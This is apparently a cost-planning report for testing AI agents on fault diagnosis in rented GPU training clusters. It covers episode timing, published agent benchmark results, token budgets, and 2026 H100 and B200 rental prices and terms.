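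Start-up time depends on what the job loads at least as much as on how many nodes it has. A language-model job on 1,440 machines took about four and a half minutes to launch its processes, build the model, load the checkpoint and prepare its data. The same steps took 16 minutes on 384 machines for a model that also handled images, because its checkpoint was much larger and its data took longer to prepare. An evaluator can shorten a test's start-up by choosing a small checkpoint and installing the software in advance. ByteDance's improved procedure, which reuses the results of earlier starts, cut start-up time by about half.

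The job then has to run for a while without a fault, so the agent has normal behaviour to compare against. Ant's tool takes its baseline from the first 100 rounds of communication or the first two minutes, whichever is shorter. A baseline for the speed of whole training steps takes longer, especially as the first step can be slow. In Meta's very large jobs, the first step took several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step.

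A new job can also have natural stalls that look like faults. In one of Tencent's cases, the job compiled a new version of a piece of GPU code whenever it received a new combination of image sizes. One operation that normally took at most 160 milliseconds took 6.3 seconds. The job kept the compiled versions only in memory, so it lost them at every restart. An episode starts with a new job, so it could have the same stalls, and an agent might reasonably report them as the problem. Tencent removed them by saving the compiled code to disk and compiling the likely versions before training.

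### From the fault to the alarm

Once the evaluator injects the fault, a person or a monitoring system has to notice it. ByteDance's monitoring system detects a lost GPU within 10 seconds and a crashed network card within 30. Without such monitoring, the job waits for PyTorch's timeout of about ten minutes. Before Ant introduced its tool, its watchdog reported a hang only after 30 minutes, and users took about an hour to notice a slowdown. Waiting 30 minutes on 24 nodes costs $576 at the planning price, before the agent has read any logs.

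Gu and colleagues set their tool to report a hang after five minutes, which leaves time for ordinary pauses such as saving a checkpoint. On their cluster, 97% of stalls that lasted longer than that never recovered. Waiting five minutes on 24 nodes costs $96.

For slowdowns, the tool looks at one minute of communication at a time. It picks the round in which the ranks' times differ most and compares the longest time in that round with the baseline:

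slowdown = (longest time − baseline) ÷ baseline

It usually raises an alarm when this ratio exceeds about 3, meaning communication took more than four times as long as normal, and it ignores slowdowns that do not recur. Milder slowdowns can therefore go unreported. The evaluator then has to tell the agent that something is wrong, as the user did in the AMD incident.

The evaluator knows when the fault began and could alert the agent immediately. This saves rent but changes the task, because an agent that starts before the watchdog aborts the job can still inspect the stuck processes, while one that starts later has only the records. Either test is fair, but the evaluator should use the same one for every agent.

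### How long agents take to investigate

No published study reports how long different agents take to diagnose injected faults on a live GPU cluster. The closest measurements come from SREGym, Clark and colleagues' benchmark for agents that repair cloud services. SREGym runs real applications and injects a fault into the software, the operating system or the simulated hardware. The agent can read logs and measurements and issue commands. It first submits a written diagnosis, which a language model grades with nine yes-or-no questions. It then tries to repair the system, and a program checks whether the system has recovered. Each agent has 30 minutes and attempts every problem three times.

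| Agent and model | Correct diagnoses | Average time to diagnosis | Average time to repair | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 1.9 min | 12.9 min | 0.81 million |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 11.2 min | 22.5 min | 0.41 million |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 4.9 min | 11.7 min | 1.47 million |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 2.9 min | 6.3 min | 1.98 million |

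These results are from tests without distractions, and runs that reached the time limit count as 30 minutes. Clark and colleagues also ran the test with harmless background distractions, such as short network delays. With these, every agent made fewer correct diagnoses, and most took longer.

The times are short partly because agents stop too early. Clark and colleagues found that agents tended to settle on the first plausible anomaly and sometimes disregarded evidence they had found of the real cause. When a disk returned intermittent errors, Stratus and Claude Code attributed the problem to the application in every run and never examined the disk. An agent that investigated hardware faults more thoroughly would probably take longer than the averages.

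A training job also responds more slowly than a cloud service. Liu and colleagues recommend that the agent confirm its theory with two or three probes, such as a log line just before each collective call. If the agent adds these to the training script, the job has to restart and reach the fault again before they produce evidence. Each attempt adds several minutes of start-up time.

A two-hour episode is realistic only if the agent also has monitoring data of reasonable quality. At Ant, engineers working by hand needed an average of 47 hours to find the cause of a hang and 74 hours for a slowdown, although each figure comes from only four cases. Holding 24 nodes for 47 hours would cost about $54,000. Zhou and colleagues report that early experience at Tencent suggests agents that start from the output of ARGUS can cut the average diagnosis time from tens of minutes to a few minutes.

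### Confirming the answer and clearing up

A rerun shows whether the agent's repair worked. For a hang, the job only has to pass the point at which it stopped. For a fault that comes and goes, a short rerun can succeed by luck. If slow spells begin at random, the chance of seeing none in a rerun, even though nothing has changed, is

chance of a clean rerun = e^(−length of rerun ÷ average gap between spells)

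If failures occur ten minutes apart on average, a ten-minute rerun has a 37% chance of looking healthy even when nothing has been repaired. A 30-minute rerun reduces that chance to 5%. As a rule, the rerun should last three times the average gap between failures.

Some operators would accept a less exact answer to skip part of this work. ByteDance prefers to remove a whole group of eight suspect machines quickly, even though six or seven of them may be healthy, because thousands of other GPUs are waiting. An evaluator therefore has to decide before the test whether naming the right group counts as a success. If it does, episodes can be shorter, but an agent on a four-node cluster could pass by reporting two of the nodes as suspect when only one is faulty.

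Before the next episode, the evaluator has to remove the fault and undo whatever the agent changed. Diagnostic programs can also leave faults behind. At ByteDance, one removed a setting that kept the GPUs at a fixed speed, and training slowed down. Wan and colleagues measured 46 seconds to restart only the training program on 128 machines, compared with 454 seconds to return the job to the queue and set everything up again. The slower method is safer when the agent was allowed to change the machines.

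### The two-hour reference episode

The reference episode lasts two hours, with a half-hour variant for simple faults and an eight-hour variant for difficult ones. All the times in this table are assumptions, guided by the measurements above:

| Phase, in minutes | Short | Reference | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation and health checks | 2 | 10 | 15 |
| Job start | 4 | 8 | 15 |
| Warm-up and healthy baseline | 2 | 12 | 30 |
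| Fault onset | 1 | 3 | 60 |
| Detection | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Agent's investigation | 10 | 45 | 240 |
| Confirming rerun | 5 | 27 | 90 |
| Reset | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| **Total** | **30** | **120** | **480** |

The short episode suits a mismatched collective on nodes that already have the software installed. The job hangs soon after the injection, the tool detects the hang after five minutes, and the evaluator restarts only the training program.

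In the reference episode, the agent has the 30 minutes that Clark and colleagues allow, plus 15 minutes for one restart with probes. The rerun takes eight minutes to start and then trains for 19 minutes. By the rule above, this is long enough for slow spells that occur about every six minutes.

The long episode allows time for a fault that takes an hour to appear and for the agent to test several wrong theories. When ByteDance jobs began to produce invalid numbers, getting from locating the fault to a successful restart took 71 minutes on average and up to two hours. Even eight hours would be too short for the hardest cases, such as ByteDance's silent data corruption.

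The agent's investigation takes up 45 of the 120 minutes in the reference episode, so an agent that works twice as fast reduces the rent by only 19%. In the short episode, two thirds of the time is outside the agent's control.

At the planning price and 100% utilisation, the GPU rent for one episode is:

| Cluster | 0.5 hours | 2 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 nodes | $96 | $384 | $1,536 |
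| 24 nodes | $576 | $2,304 | $9,216 |
| 128 nodes | $3,072 | $12,288 | $49,152 |

The most expensive episode in the table costs 512 times as much as the cheapest, so choosing the cluster size and duration to suit each fault can save a lot of money. If half the faults in a test are mismatched collectives that four nodes can reproduce in half an hour, running those collectives as reference episodes would cost 24 times as much as necessary.

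### The price of thinking

While the agent reads and reasons, the cluster costs more than the agent does. In SREGym, Codex used 1.98 million tokens and took 6.3 minutes on average to complete a repair, or roughly 0.3 million tokens a minute. At an assumed average price of $5 per million input and output tokens, the agent costs about $1.60 a minute. The GPUs cost twice as much on four nodes, 12 times as much on 24 nodes and 65 times as much on 128.

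On a 24-node cluster, a faster model saves more money than one with cheaper tokens. Finishing 15 minutes sooner saves $288 in rent, which would pay for about 58 million tokens at the assumed price.

By the same arithmetic, agents that work in parallel can save money. Three agents could read the logs of different ranks at the same time and use three times as many tokens a minute, for an extra $3.20 or so. On 24 nodes, this pays for itself if it shortens the investigation by more than about 13%. The test would then measure a team of agents, so the evaluator should not compare the result with a single agent's as if the two had the same resources.

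### How long to let the agent try

A strict time limit reduces the cost of a test, but it can make an agent look less able than it is. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved agents' performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. For about 8% of the tasks in AISI's collection of short cybersecurity tasks, agents needed at least 10 million tokens to succeed, and some tasks took up to 50 million. No model with a budget below 30 million tokens completed a longer exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

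AISI found that agents need more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person longer, so a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. Newer models also gained more from larger budgets than older ones did, so a budget that was generous for last year's agent may hide much of this year's improvement.

These are limits on tokens, but most of the cost on a cluster is rent, which depends on time. At Codex's pace in SREGym, 10 million tokens would take about half an hour and 50 million would take more than two and a half hours. On 24 nodes, going from 10 million to 50 million adds $200 in tokens and about $2,400 in rent, which more than doubles the cost of the reference episode. The conversion from tokens to time is rough because an agent uses hardly any tokens while it waits for a job to restart.

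More time does not help on every task. AISI's models stopped improving within their usual budget on a set of medical questions. The gains seem largest where an agent can check its own work. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares two security benchmarks. Larger budgets raised the success rate on Cybench, where agents attack systems, but more spending and tool use brought no meaningful improvement on BOTS, where agents investigate recorded attacks.

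Reading the records of a crashed training job resembles investigating an attack, and an agent that has missed the important clue may gain little from another hour with the same logs. But an agent on a live cluster can also test its theory by changing something and watching the result, and AISI would expect more time to help with that. The benefit of a longer time limit therefore probably depends on whether the agent is allowed to run experiments.

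An evaluator can use a pilot to set the time limit. *Beyond Success Rate* applies smaller budgets to completed runs by counting a success only if the agent reached it within the smaller budget. The same method works for time. If the agent has two hours on each pilot fault, the evaluator can count how many it solved within 15, 30 and 60 minutes, and set the limit where more time adds few solved faults. The evaluator can't learn from 30-minute runs what the agent would have done in two hours. An agent that knows its deadline may plan differently, so a few runs with the final limit are a sensible check.

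A longer time limit adds rent only for the runs that are unfinished at the shorter one. If 30% of investigations are still going after 30 minutes, allowing those another half hour costs at most $576 each on 24 nodes. That averages $173 across all episodes, or 7.5% of the reference rent. This holds only if the next episode can start as soon as the current one ends.

Whether to allow the extra time also depends on what the score is for. A company that wants to use an agent on its own cluster has to pay for idle GPUs during every real failure, so it may only need to know whether the agent succeeds within 30 minutes. A government institute that wants to know whether agents can do this work at all needs the longer limit, at least for faults the agent hasn't solved in the first 30 minutes.

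## What a GPU-hour on a rented cluster costs in late 2026

In the second half of 2026, advertised prices for renting one H100 for an hour ranged from $0.79 to about $12.29. At those prices, the GPUs for a reference episode would cost between $303 and $4,719. Much of the difference depends on what the price includes, such as a fast network to other GPUs and a promise that the provider won't reclaim the GPU during a run.

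### Why the cheapest H100 is the wrong one

Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing* lists H100s from $0.79 per GPU-hour if the company may reclaim them at any time. Nebius is a neocloud, a smaller cloud provider that specialises in GPUs. Renting 192 of these GPUs one by one would not necessarily give an evaluator a cluster, because they might be far apart and connected only by an ordinary network. The training job would then run slowly even before the evaluator injected a fault, and the evaluator would mark an agent wrong for correctly blaming the network.

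Single GPUs are often rented without the network a multi-node test needs. Cantech's *Why GPU Cloud Pricing Is So Confusing in 2026* cites a June survey showing that many neoclouds advertise InfiniBand, a fast network common in training clusters, but often sell it only with reserved or custom contracts.

The machines also have to be available at the same time, because a 24-node job can't start on 23 nodes. If the last node arrives an hour late, the other 184 GPUs cost $1,104 at the planning price while they sit idle. Even small clusters were hard to find early in the year. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports in *The Great GPU Shortage* that when it looked for eight nodes of H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had sold out.

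### Four ways to rent

On-demand nodes are the most flexible. The customer pays by the hour or minute and can stop at any time, but the provider doesn't promise that nodes will be available. InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold Out Through 2027, With On Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026) reports, based on remarks by Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has sold most of its large committed capacity through 2027 and reserves some capacity for on-demand customers. Engineers discussing the remarks said they had trouble getting even ordinary on-demand machines.

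Interruptible nodes, also called spot or preemptible, are usually much cheaper, but the provider can take them back. Losing any one node ends a 24-node episode. Suppose, as an assumption, that each node has a 2% chance of being reclaimed within two hours, independently of the others:

chance of finishing = 0.98^24 = 62%

More than a third of the episodes would fail, but the price could make up for it. Spheron, a GPU marketplace, offers interruptible H100s at $2.21, or about $3.60 per usable GPU-hour at that failure rate. The harder problem is getting 24 neighbouring nodes on these terms. Interruptible prices can also rise sharply. Nebius may change them every 15 minutes, and SemiAnalysis reports that early in 2026 customers were competing to pay $14 an hour at AWS for interruptible B200s, a newer NVIDIA GPU.

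Interruptions can bias the results too. A reclaimed node looks like a real hardware failure, so the agent may spend its time diagnosing the wrong event. Long episodes are also interrupted more often, so discarding interrupted episodes leaves too many faults that the agent solved quickly. Interruptible nodes are better suited to developing the faults, when an interruption only wastes time.

A short reservation secures a fixed number of nodes for fixed dates. AWS sells these as Capacity Blocks, and the neocloud Lambda sells them as 1-Click Clusters. Both include a fast network between the nodes, so they are the closest match for a live test. The customer pays for the whole period, including hours when the cluster is idle.

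For nodes that the provider can't take back, hourly prices are lowest on long contracts. According to SemiAnalysis, most GPU rental is under contracts of at least six months, and large neoclouds prefer a year or more. Customers typically pay about a quarter in advance.

### What the providers charge

Lambda listed H100 clusters in October 2026 at $6.16 per GPU-hour for 16 GPUs, $5.85 for 64 and $5.54 for 256. Its B200 clusters cost $9.86, $9.36 and $8.87 at the same sizes. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* gives the reservation rates from July, and Nebius's on-demand prices are from November. Spheron collected the other on-demand prices below from the providers' published rates.

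| Provider and product | Date in 2026 | H100 | B200 | Minimum term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nebius, on demand | November | $4.50 | $8.50 | None |
| AWS, Capacity Block in the US | July | $5.19 | $12.36 | One day |
| Lambda, 64-GPU cluster | October | $5.85 | $9.36 | Two weeks |
| CoreWeave, on demand | Undated | $6.16 | – | None |
| AWS, on demand | October | $6.88 | – | None |
| Azure, on demand | July | $12.29 | – | None |

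CoreWeave rents H100s only in nodes of eight, at $49.24 an hour per node. This restriction doesn't affect evaluators who need whole nodes, though Spheron considers it a drawback for customers who need one GPU.

AWS planned to revise its reservation rates again in October. If it raised the H100 rate by 15%, as it did in January for the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, the rate would go from $5.191 to $5.97. AWS charged the same $5.97 in July for one of its two types of H200 node, so a buyer quoted that price would need to check which GPU it refers to.

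Prices also vary by location. AWS charged $4.72 for reserved H100s in London, Tokyo and several other places outside the US, 9% less than in its US regions. Distance should matter little to the agent, which exchanges only text with the cluster, but the evaluator may have to move training data.

Newer GPUs are a poor buy for most of these tests. B200s cost 60% more than H100s at Lambda and 138% more at AWS, but much of an episode is spent waiting for timeouts and for the agent to read, and a faster GPU does little to shorten either. B200s make sense when the fault depends on that hardware or when the operator has a B200 cluster and wants results for that type.

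Older GPUs are a serious alternative to H100s. AWS listed reserved nodes with A100s, the previous generation, at $1.475 per GPU-hour. Twenty-four of these nodes cost $283 an hour, compared with $997 for 24 H100 nodes. A job will hang on either type of GPU if a rank skips a collective, but the evaluator would still have to check that slow links and slow GPUs produce similar symptoms on the older machines.

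### Rules that come with a reservation

AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML* sets a limit of 64 nodes per block and 256 nodes across an organisation on any date, with lower limits for some node types in some regions. A 24-node cluster fits easily into one block, but a 128-node cluster needs at least two. AWS places the nodes within a block close together but doesn't guarantee that separate blocks will be near each other. Customers can't request adjacent blocks either, because these reservations don't support placement groups. A slower connection between blocks could distort a test of network congestion, which is the main reason to rent 128 nodes.

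A block can start between 30 minutes and eight weeks after the customer searches for one. It can last up to six months, according to AI Radar, a site that summarises AWS announcements. The customer pays for the whole block when booking, at that day's rate, even if AWS raises its prices before the block starts. An evaluator who knows when AWS will next revise its prices can therefore book just before then.

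AWS doesn't let customers cancel, move or split a block. The standard set takes 600 hours, or 25 days, if its reference episodes run one after another. A four-week block of 24 H100 nodes would cover it with three days to spare, and the evaluator would owe about $670,000 on the day of booking. Discovering that an injected fault doesn't work is much safer on a small cluster than after paying for this block.

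AWS starts shutting down a block's machines at 11:00 UTC on the last day, half an hour before the reservation ends. An evaluator should copy the logs before then and avoid starting an episode that can't finish in time.

### The smallest bill

A minimum term sets a floor under the bill:

minimum bill = GPUs × hours in the minimum term × price

Renting 64 H100s at Lambda for 336 hours (two weeks) at $5.85 per GPU-hour costs about $125,800. An evaluator who needs the cluster for only four hours would use 256 of the 21,504 GPU-hours and pay about $491 per GPU-hour used.

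ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices* gives one day as the shortest AWS reservation, so the floor is much lower there:

| Cluster of H100s | AWS, one day | Lambda, two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 nodes | $3,987 | $66,232 |
| 24 nodes | $23,920 | $377,395 |
| 128 nodes | $127,574 | $1,906,115 |

These figures use AWS's July rate for the US. For Lambda, we assume that a cluster between two listed sizes is billed at the smaller size's rate, and that Lambda would offer 1,024 GPUs at its 256-GPU rate.

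Lambda's two-week minimum matters most for small tests. Running 20 faults with three trials each as reference episodes on 24 nodes takes five days. Lambda would charge for 14 days, which raises the effective price from $5.85 to $16.38 per GPU-hour. The standard set takes more than two weeks, so the minimum doesn't affect its price.

A one-year contract has a much higher floor. SemiAnalysis put the price of such contracts at $2.35 per H100-hour in March 2026. A year of 24 nodes would cost about $3.95 million at that rate. Compared with short rentals at $6, the contract pays off only if the evaluator uses the cluster for more than 39% of the year:

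$2.35 ÷ $6 = 39%, or 143 days

That is enough time for almost six standard sets. A lab that trains models between tests could easily use that much, but an evaluator with one test to run could not.

### Why market indexes show lower prices

News reports often give H100 prices much lower than Lambda's price for a 64-GPU cluster. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) uses an index of completed neocloud rentals on 16 October. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives an implied rental price of $2.95 on 28 November. Both figures are about half of Lambda's price.

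One reason is that a customer who signs for a year spares the provider the work of finding many short-term customers and the risk of idle machines between them. The October index gives more weight to high-volume rentals, so it probably leans toward large customers who get good terms. It also covers only neoclouds, so it leaves out the higher prices at AWS and Azure.

Posted prices can also differ from what customers pay. SemiAnalysis says providers negotiate most contracts privately and often adjust their public prices only after the contract market has moved. In the same week of October, the median advertised on-demand price was $3.53, across 36 listings from 34 providers. That is $0.79 above the transaction index and $2.32 below Lambda's 64-GPU price. EconoTimes warns that the two measures use different data and periods, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the cluster and the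 short rental term explain more of the gap between the index and Lambda's price than negotiation does.

The November readings for other GPUs should also be read with caution. The H200 reading was $6.88, up 14.7% in a week and 2.3 times the H100 reading, while Nebius charges only 20% more for an H200 than for an H100. The two GPUs are similar, so the large gap may mean that their readings come from different mixes of sellers and contracts. The B200 reading of $9.52 is close to Lambda's list price, so the discount seen in the H100 figures doesn't apply to every GPU.

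An evaluator can use these indexes to track whether rental prices are rising or falling. They are a poor basis for a grant application, because no provider has to rent out 24 networked nodes for a few weeks at the market's average price.

### A year of rising prices

GPU rental prices rose through most of the year. SemiAnalysis found that the price of one-year H100 contracts rose 38%, from $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows that the middle half of these contracts cost $2.10 to $2.70 in April, and that on-demand H100s were sold out from February.

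According to SemiAnalysis, older GPUs did not get cheaper when the faster B200 arrived, although many people had expected them to. Demand for running AI models, especially coding agents, grew quickly, and a shortage of memory chips made new servers more expensive. Some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters, and customers renewed old H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier.

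Prices for short reservations also rose. AWS raised its H200 reservation prices by 15% in January, and Converge Digest's *AWS Raises EC2 Prices by About 20% for AI GPU Reservations* (2026) reported a second increase from 1 July. Together, the two increases raised the price of one type of H200 node by 38%, from $34.61 to $47.76 an hour. The price of a reserved H100 node in Ohio rose from $31.46 an hour in March 2025 to $41.53 in July 2026.

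On-demand prices also rose. Nebius charged $3.50 per H200-hour from October 2025 and $5.40 in November 2026, an increase of 54%. A budget based on the older price would now cover only about two thirds of the planned episodes.

Evidence on prices and supply at the end of the year is mixed. In the last week of November, the B200 reading rose 4.7%, while that for the newer B300 fell 5.7% to $10.85. *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*, published by The Information, describes a sudden excess of supply in recent weeks. A few days later, *Cloud cost management gets insurance backing in the AI era* (Stevens, 2026) quoted Aran Khanna, who runs the start-up Archera, as saying that access to a B300 requires a two-year commitment and 25 to 30% upfront. Archera sells insurance against such commitments, so Khanna has a reason to stress them. The two reports could also both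 be true if sellers have spare servers but refuse to rent them for only two weeks.

### Storage, software and tax

Storage costs little compared with the GPUs. Nebius charges $0.08 per gibibyte per month for a filesystem that all nodes can share. If a test needs 10 tebibytes for checkpoints, training data and logs, storage costs $819 a month, as much as renting 24 nodes for 43 minutes at the planning price. After the test, the evaluator can move the data to Nebius's standard object storage, which is slower to work with but costs about $150 a month.

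The operating system can cost more than the storage. AWS charges nothing extra for ordinary Linux but adds $1.84 per node-hour for Red Hat Enterprise Linux, a commercial version, which is about $1,060 a day on 24 nodes.

Tax can make a larger difference than either. Lambda and Nebius both list their prices before tax. If an evaluator has to pay 20% value-added tax and can't reclaim it, Lambda's $5.85 becomes $7.02, and the two-week minimum for 64 GPUs rises by about $25,200. Companies can usually reclaim this tax, but universities and public bodies often can't.

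### Why $6 is the planning price

The six H100 prices in the provider table have a median of $6.00. The close match is partly luck, because the list is short, its prices are from different dates, and it mixes reservations with on-demand nodes. But the middle four prices range only from $5.19 to $6.88 and include both of the short reservations that best suit a live test. The median also limits the effect of Azure's price, which is far above the rest.

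A planning price of $6 leaves a small margin over Lambda's $5.85 and a larger one over AWS's July rate, which AWS may since have raised. The $6 excludes tax and the cost of idle days in a minimum term, which depend on the evaluator and the schedule and so belong on separate budget lines.

The low alternative is $4.50, Nebius's on-demand price. It suits an evaluator who has confirmed that the provider can supply all the nodes at once on a fast network, or who can rent for several months and negotiate. The high alternative is $10, a round figure for B200 clusters that falls between Lambda's prices and AWS's. It also covers an evaluator who needs H100s at short notice and has to accept an expensive offer.

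| Price per GPU-hour | Rent per minute, 24 nodes | Reference episode |
|---|---|---|
| $4.50 (low) | $14.40 | $1,728 |
| $6 (planning) | $19.20 | $2,304 |
| $10 (high) | $32.00 | $3,840 |

Rent is proportional to the hourly price, so an evaluator with a new quote can update any rental figure based on $6 per GPU-hour by multiplying it by the new price and dividing by six. At $7.50, for example, the rent for the reference episode rises to $2,880.

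## The full bill and how to lower it

The standard set has 300 reference episodes, each using a cluster for two hours. At $6 per GPU-hour, the rent is about $115,000 on 4 nodes, $691,000 on 24 and $3.7 million on 128. The table below changes one assumption at a time and keeps utilisation at 100%.

| Assumption changed | 4 nodes | 24 nodes | 128 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $115,200 | $691,200 | $3,686,400 |
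| Half-hour episodes | $28,800 | $172,800 | $921,600 |
| Eight-hour episodes | $460,800 | $2,764,800 | $14,745,600 |
| $4.50 per GPU-hour | $86,400 | $518,400 | $2,764,800 |
| $10 per GPU-hour | $192,000 | $1,152,000 | $6,144,000 |
| 60 episodes | $23,040 | $138,240 | $737,280 |
| 600 episodes | $230,400 | $1,382,400 | $7,372,800 |

Cluster size affects the total cost most. The largest cluster costs 32 times as much as the smallest. Across their ranges, episode length changes the bill 16-fold, the number of episodes 10-fold, and the price per GPU-hour only 2.2-fold. Negotiating the price down from $6 to $4.50 per GPU-hour saves 25%, but running a third of the faults on 4 nodes instead of 24 saves slightly more.

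### Paid time that produces no result

Utilisation below 100% raises all of these figures. At an assumed 70%, the 24-node test needs 857 hours of cluster time to produce 600 usable hours, and the rent rises to about $987,000. Utilisation would be 70% if, for example, the evaluator discarded one episode in six and the cluster stood idle for 16% of the paid time.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, has the closest published measurement. It covers a 21.9-day training run on 6,144 GPUs, in which 77.0% of the time went into training steps that the final model kept. The figure was 73.2% before Reflection fixed several infrastructure problems and 92.3% for the last fifth of the steps. A 24-node test should have fewer hardware failures than that run, but it also breaks its own job 300 times. So 70% seems reasonable for a first attempt, and a practised team might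 get close to 90%.

Ordinary hardware failures should account for only a small part of the lost time. Lablup recorded 17 failures in 55 days on a 63-node cluster. At that rate, 24 nodes would have about three failures in four weeks. Median downtime was 3.3 hours when people restarted the job by hand and 1.9 hours with automatic retries, so three failures with manual restarts would stop the test for around ten hours in total.

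A node that is slow without failing can do more harm, because it can affect every episode. On Lablup's 63-node cluster, three nodes accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a node. Operators noticed slow nodes only by comparing speeds across sessions, so the evaluator should compare the healthy baseline speed from one episode to the next.

Failed injections and software errors probably waste more time than hardware does. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an overview of evaluation costs, reports that roughly 40% of runs on two agent benchmarks had errors in the test environment. Large training jobs also take many attempts to set up. Li and colleagues describe a job on 4,864 GPUs at ByteDance that went through 26 full starts in 21 hours, ten of them for debugging.

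### Tokens, storage and staff

Diagnosis can use very few tokens. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) compares agents that search for the root causes of incidents. The most accurate one found the cause in 88.9% of cases and took about 26 cents and 277 seconds per case. At that price, 300 diagnoses would cost about $78.

Long tasks are much more expensive. In *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of professional work in healthcare and finance, the most expensive agent cost an average of $14.76 per finance task. At that rate, 300 episodes would cost $4,428. The leading agent processed 17.8 million tokens per finance task. About 95% of them were cached input, which is text the provider has already processed and charges less to reread.

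Caching greatly reduces the cost of tokens at current prices. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache. If 95% of the 17.8 million tokens are cached input, 4% are new input and 1% are output, they cost about $16, compared with $148 without caching. Providers keep cached text only for a limited time, so they may charge the full input price again after an agent waits for a job to restart.

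For planning, it is safer to assume no such discount and use the earlier rate of $1.60 a minute for all 45 minutes of the investigation. That comes to $72 per episode and $21,600 for the standard set, about 3% of the rent.

Storage costs even less. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) describes a monitoring tool that samples every GPU ten times a second and writes about 1.5 GB per node per day. Most of the nodes in that study had four GPUs, so an eight-GPU node might write 3 GB, and 24 nodes would write about 2.6 TB in 36 days. Li and colleagues used a 413 GB checkpoint in their experiments. Ten tebibytes would hold all the telemetry and about 20 such checkpoints, for roughly $1,000 at Nebius's rate. Keeping a separate checkpoint for each episode would take 124 TB and cost about $9,200 a month, so it makes sense to start all the episodes from the same few checkpoints.

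Staff are the largest cost after rent. No published figures exist for this work, so we assume that an engineer costs $1,000 a day and needs two days to build one fault and write down its correct diagnosis. We also assume that each injection needs two hours of trial runs on four nodes, and that two people watch the cluster and check the grading throughout the test.

| Item, 24-node standard set | Assumption | Cost |
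|---|---|---|
| Usable GPU time | 115,200 GPU-hours at $6 | $691,200 |
| Lost GPU time | 70% utilisation | $296,200 |
| Trial runs of the faults | 200 hours on 4 nodes | $38,400 |
| Agent tokens | $72 per episode | $21,600 |
| Storage | 10 tebibytes for 36 days | $1,000 |
| Building the faults | 200 days at $1,000 | $200,000 |
| Running the test | 2 people for 36 days | $72,000 |
| **Total** | | **$1,320,400** |

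Rent for the main cluster makes up 75% of this bill. On four nodes, the total falls to about $498,000, and the staff cost more than the GPUs. Testing a second agent on the same 100 faults would cost less, about $1.08 million on 24 nodes, because the evaluator has already built and checked the faults.

Each fault costs $2,384 to build and check, about as much as running one episode. At those prices, trying 137 different faults once each would cost about $448,000 less than the standard set and measure the success rate just as precisely, but the evaluator would have to find 37 more distinct faults.

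### A check against a real offer

The 600 hours of episodes fit into a 28-day rental, which has 672 hours. At the $5.85 per GPU-hour that Lambda lists for clusters of 64 GPUs or more, renting 192 GPUs for that time costs

192 × 672 × $5.85 = $754,790

This is 9% more than the $691,200 in the first table, because the 72 spare hours cost more than the lower price saves. The rental would require 89% utilisation, which is optimistic for a first test. At 70%, the test would last 36 days and cost about $970,000 at Lambda's rate, close to the estimate of $987,000. Lambda doesn't charge for data transfers in or out, so copying the logs afterwards is free.

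Other teams can use some of the idle time. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 capacity blocks for ML can be shared across multiple accounts* (2026), an organisation can divide a reservation among several accounts at no extra charge. Another team could then run short jobs while the evaluator repairs a broken injection, as long as those jobs end before the next episode and don't disturb its network.

### Running several faults in one job start

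In a reference episode, it takes 30 minutes to check the nodes, start the job and record a healthy baseline. The evaluator can spread that time over several faults by leaving the job running after a successful repair and injecting the next fault into it. The rerun that confirmed the repair also serves as the new baseline. Meta's injection campaign also put many failures into each job.

After a failed repair, the evaluator has to remove the fault, restart the job and record a new baseline, which takes 20 of the 30 minutes. If half the repairs succeed, each fault after the first saves 20 minutes on average. A chain of five faults then takes 520 minutes instead of 600, which cuts the rent for the standard set by 13%, or about $92,000.

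The saving could be larger for jobs that take a long time to reach full speed. After a typical restart in Reflection's run, the first training step came within ten minutes, but the job needed a median of 34 minutes to regain 90% of its normal speed and 50 minutes to regain 95%. Reflection estimated the total time lost to a restart at roughly an hour. If a 24-node job behaved like this, it would still be speeding up during a 12-minute baseline, which could make a mild injected slowdown hard to see. Fewer restarts would then improve the measurement as well as lower the bill.

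One fault can affect the test of the next. If a throttled link stays slightly throttled, an agent that correctly reports it will be marked wrong for missing the new fault. An agent might also find the previous diagnosis in the logs. Each fault therefore needs a new agent session and clean logs. The evaluator should also change the order of the faults between trials and check whether scores fall towards the end of a chain. Faults in the same chain can share a broken node, so their results are not fully independent.

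### Releasing the nodes while the agent reads

An agent doesn't need GPUs to read logs. Once monitoring has detected the fault, the evaluator can save the logs, measurements and stack traces (which list the code each process was executing) and give the nodes to another episode. The agent works from the saved files on an ordinary server and gets the cluster back for the rerun.

The reference episode allows 45 minutes for the investigation, but only the 15 spent restarting the job with probes need the cluster. Releasing the nodes for the other 30 minutes saves 20 minutes of cluster time per episode, after allowing ten for health checks when the nodes return. This saves $115,200 over the standard set if another episode uses the released nodes, since a reserved cluster costs the same when idle.

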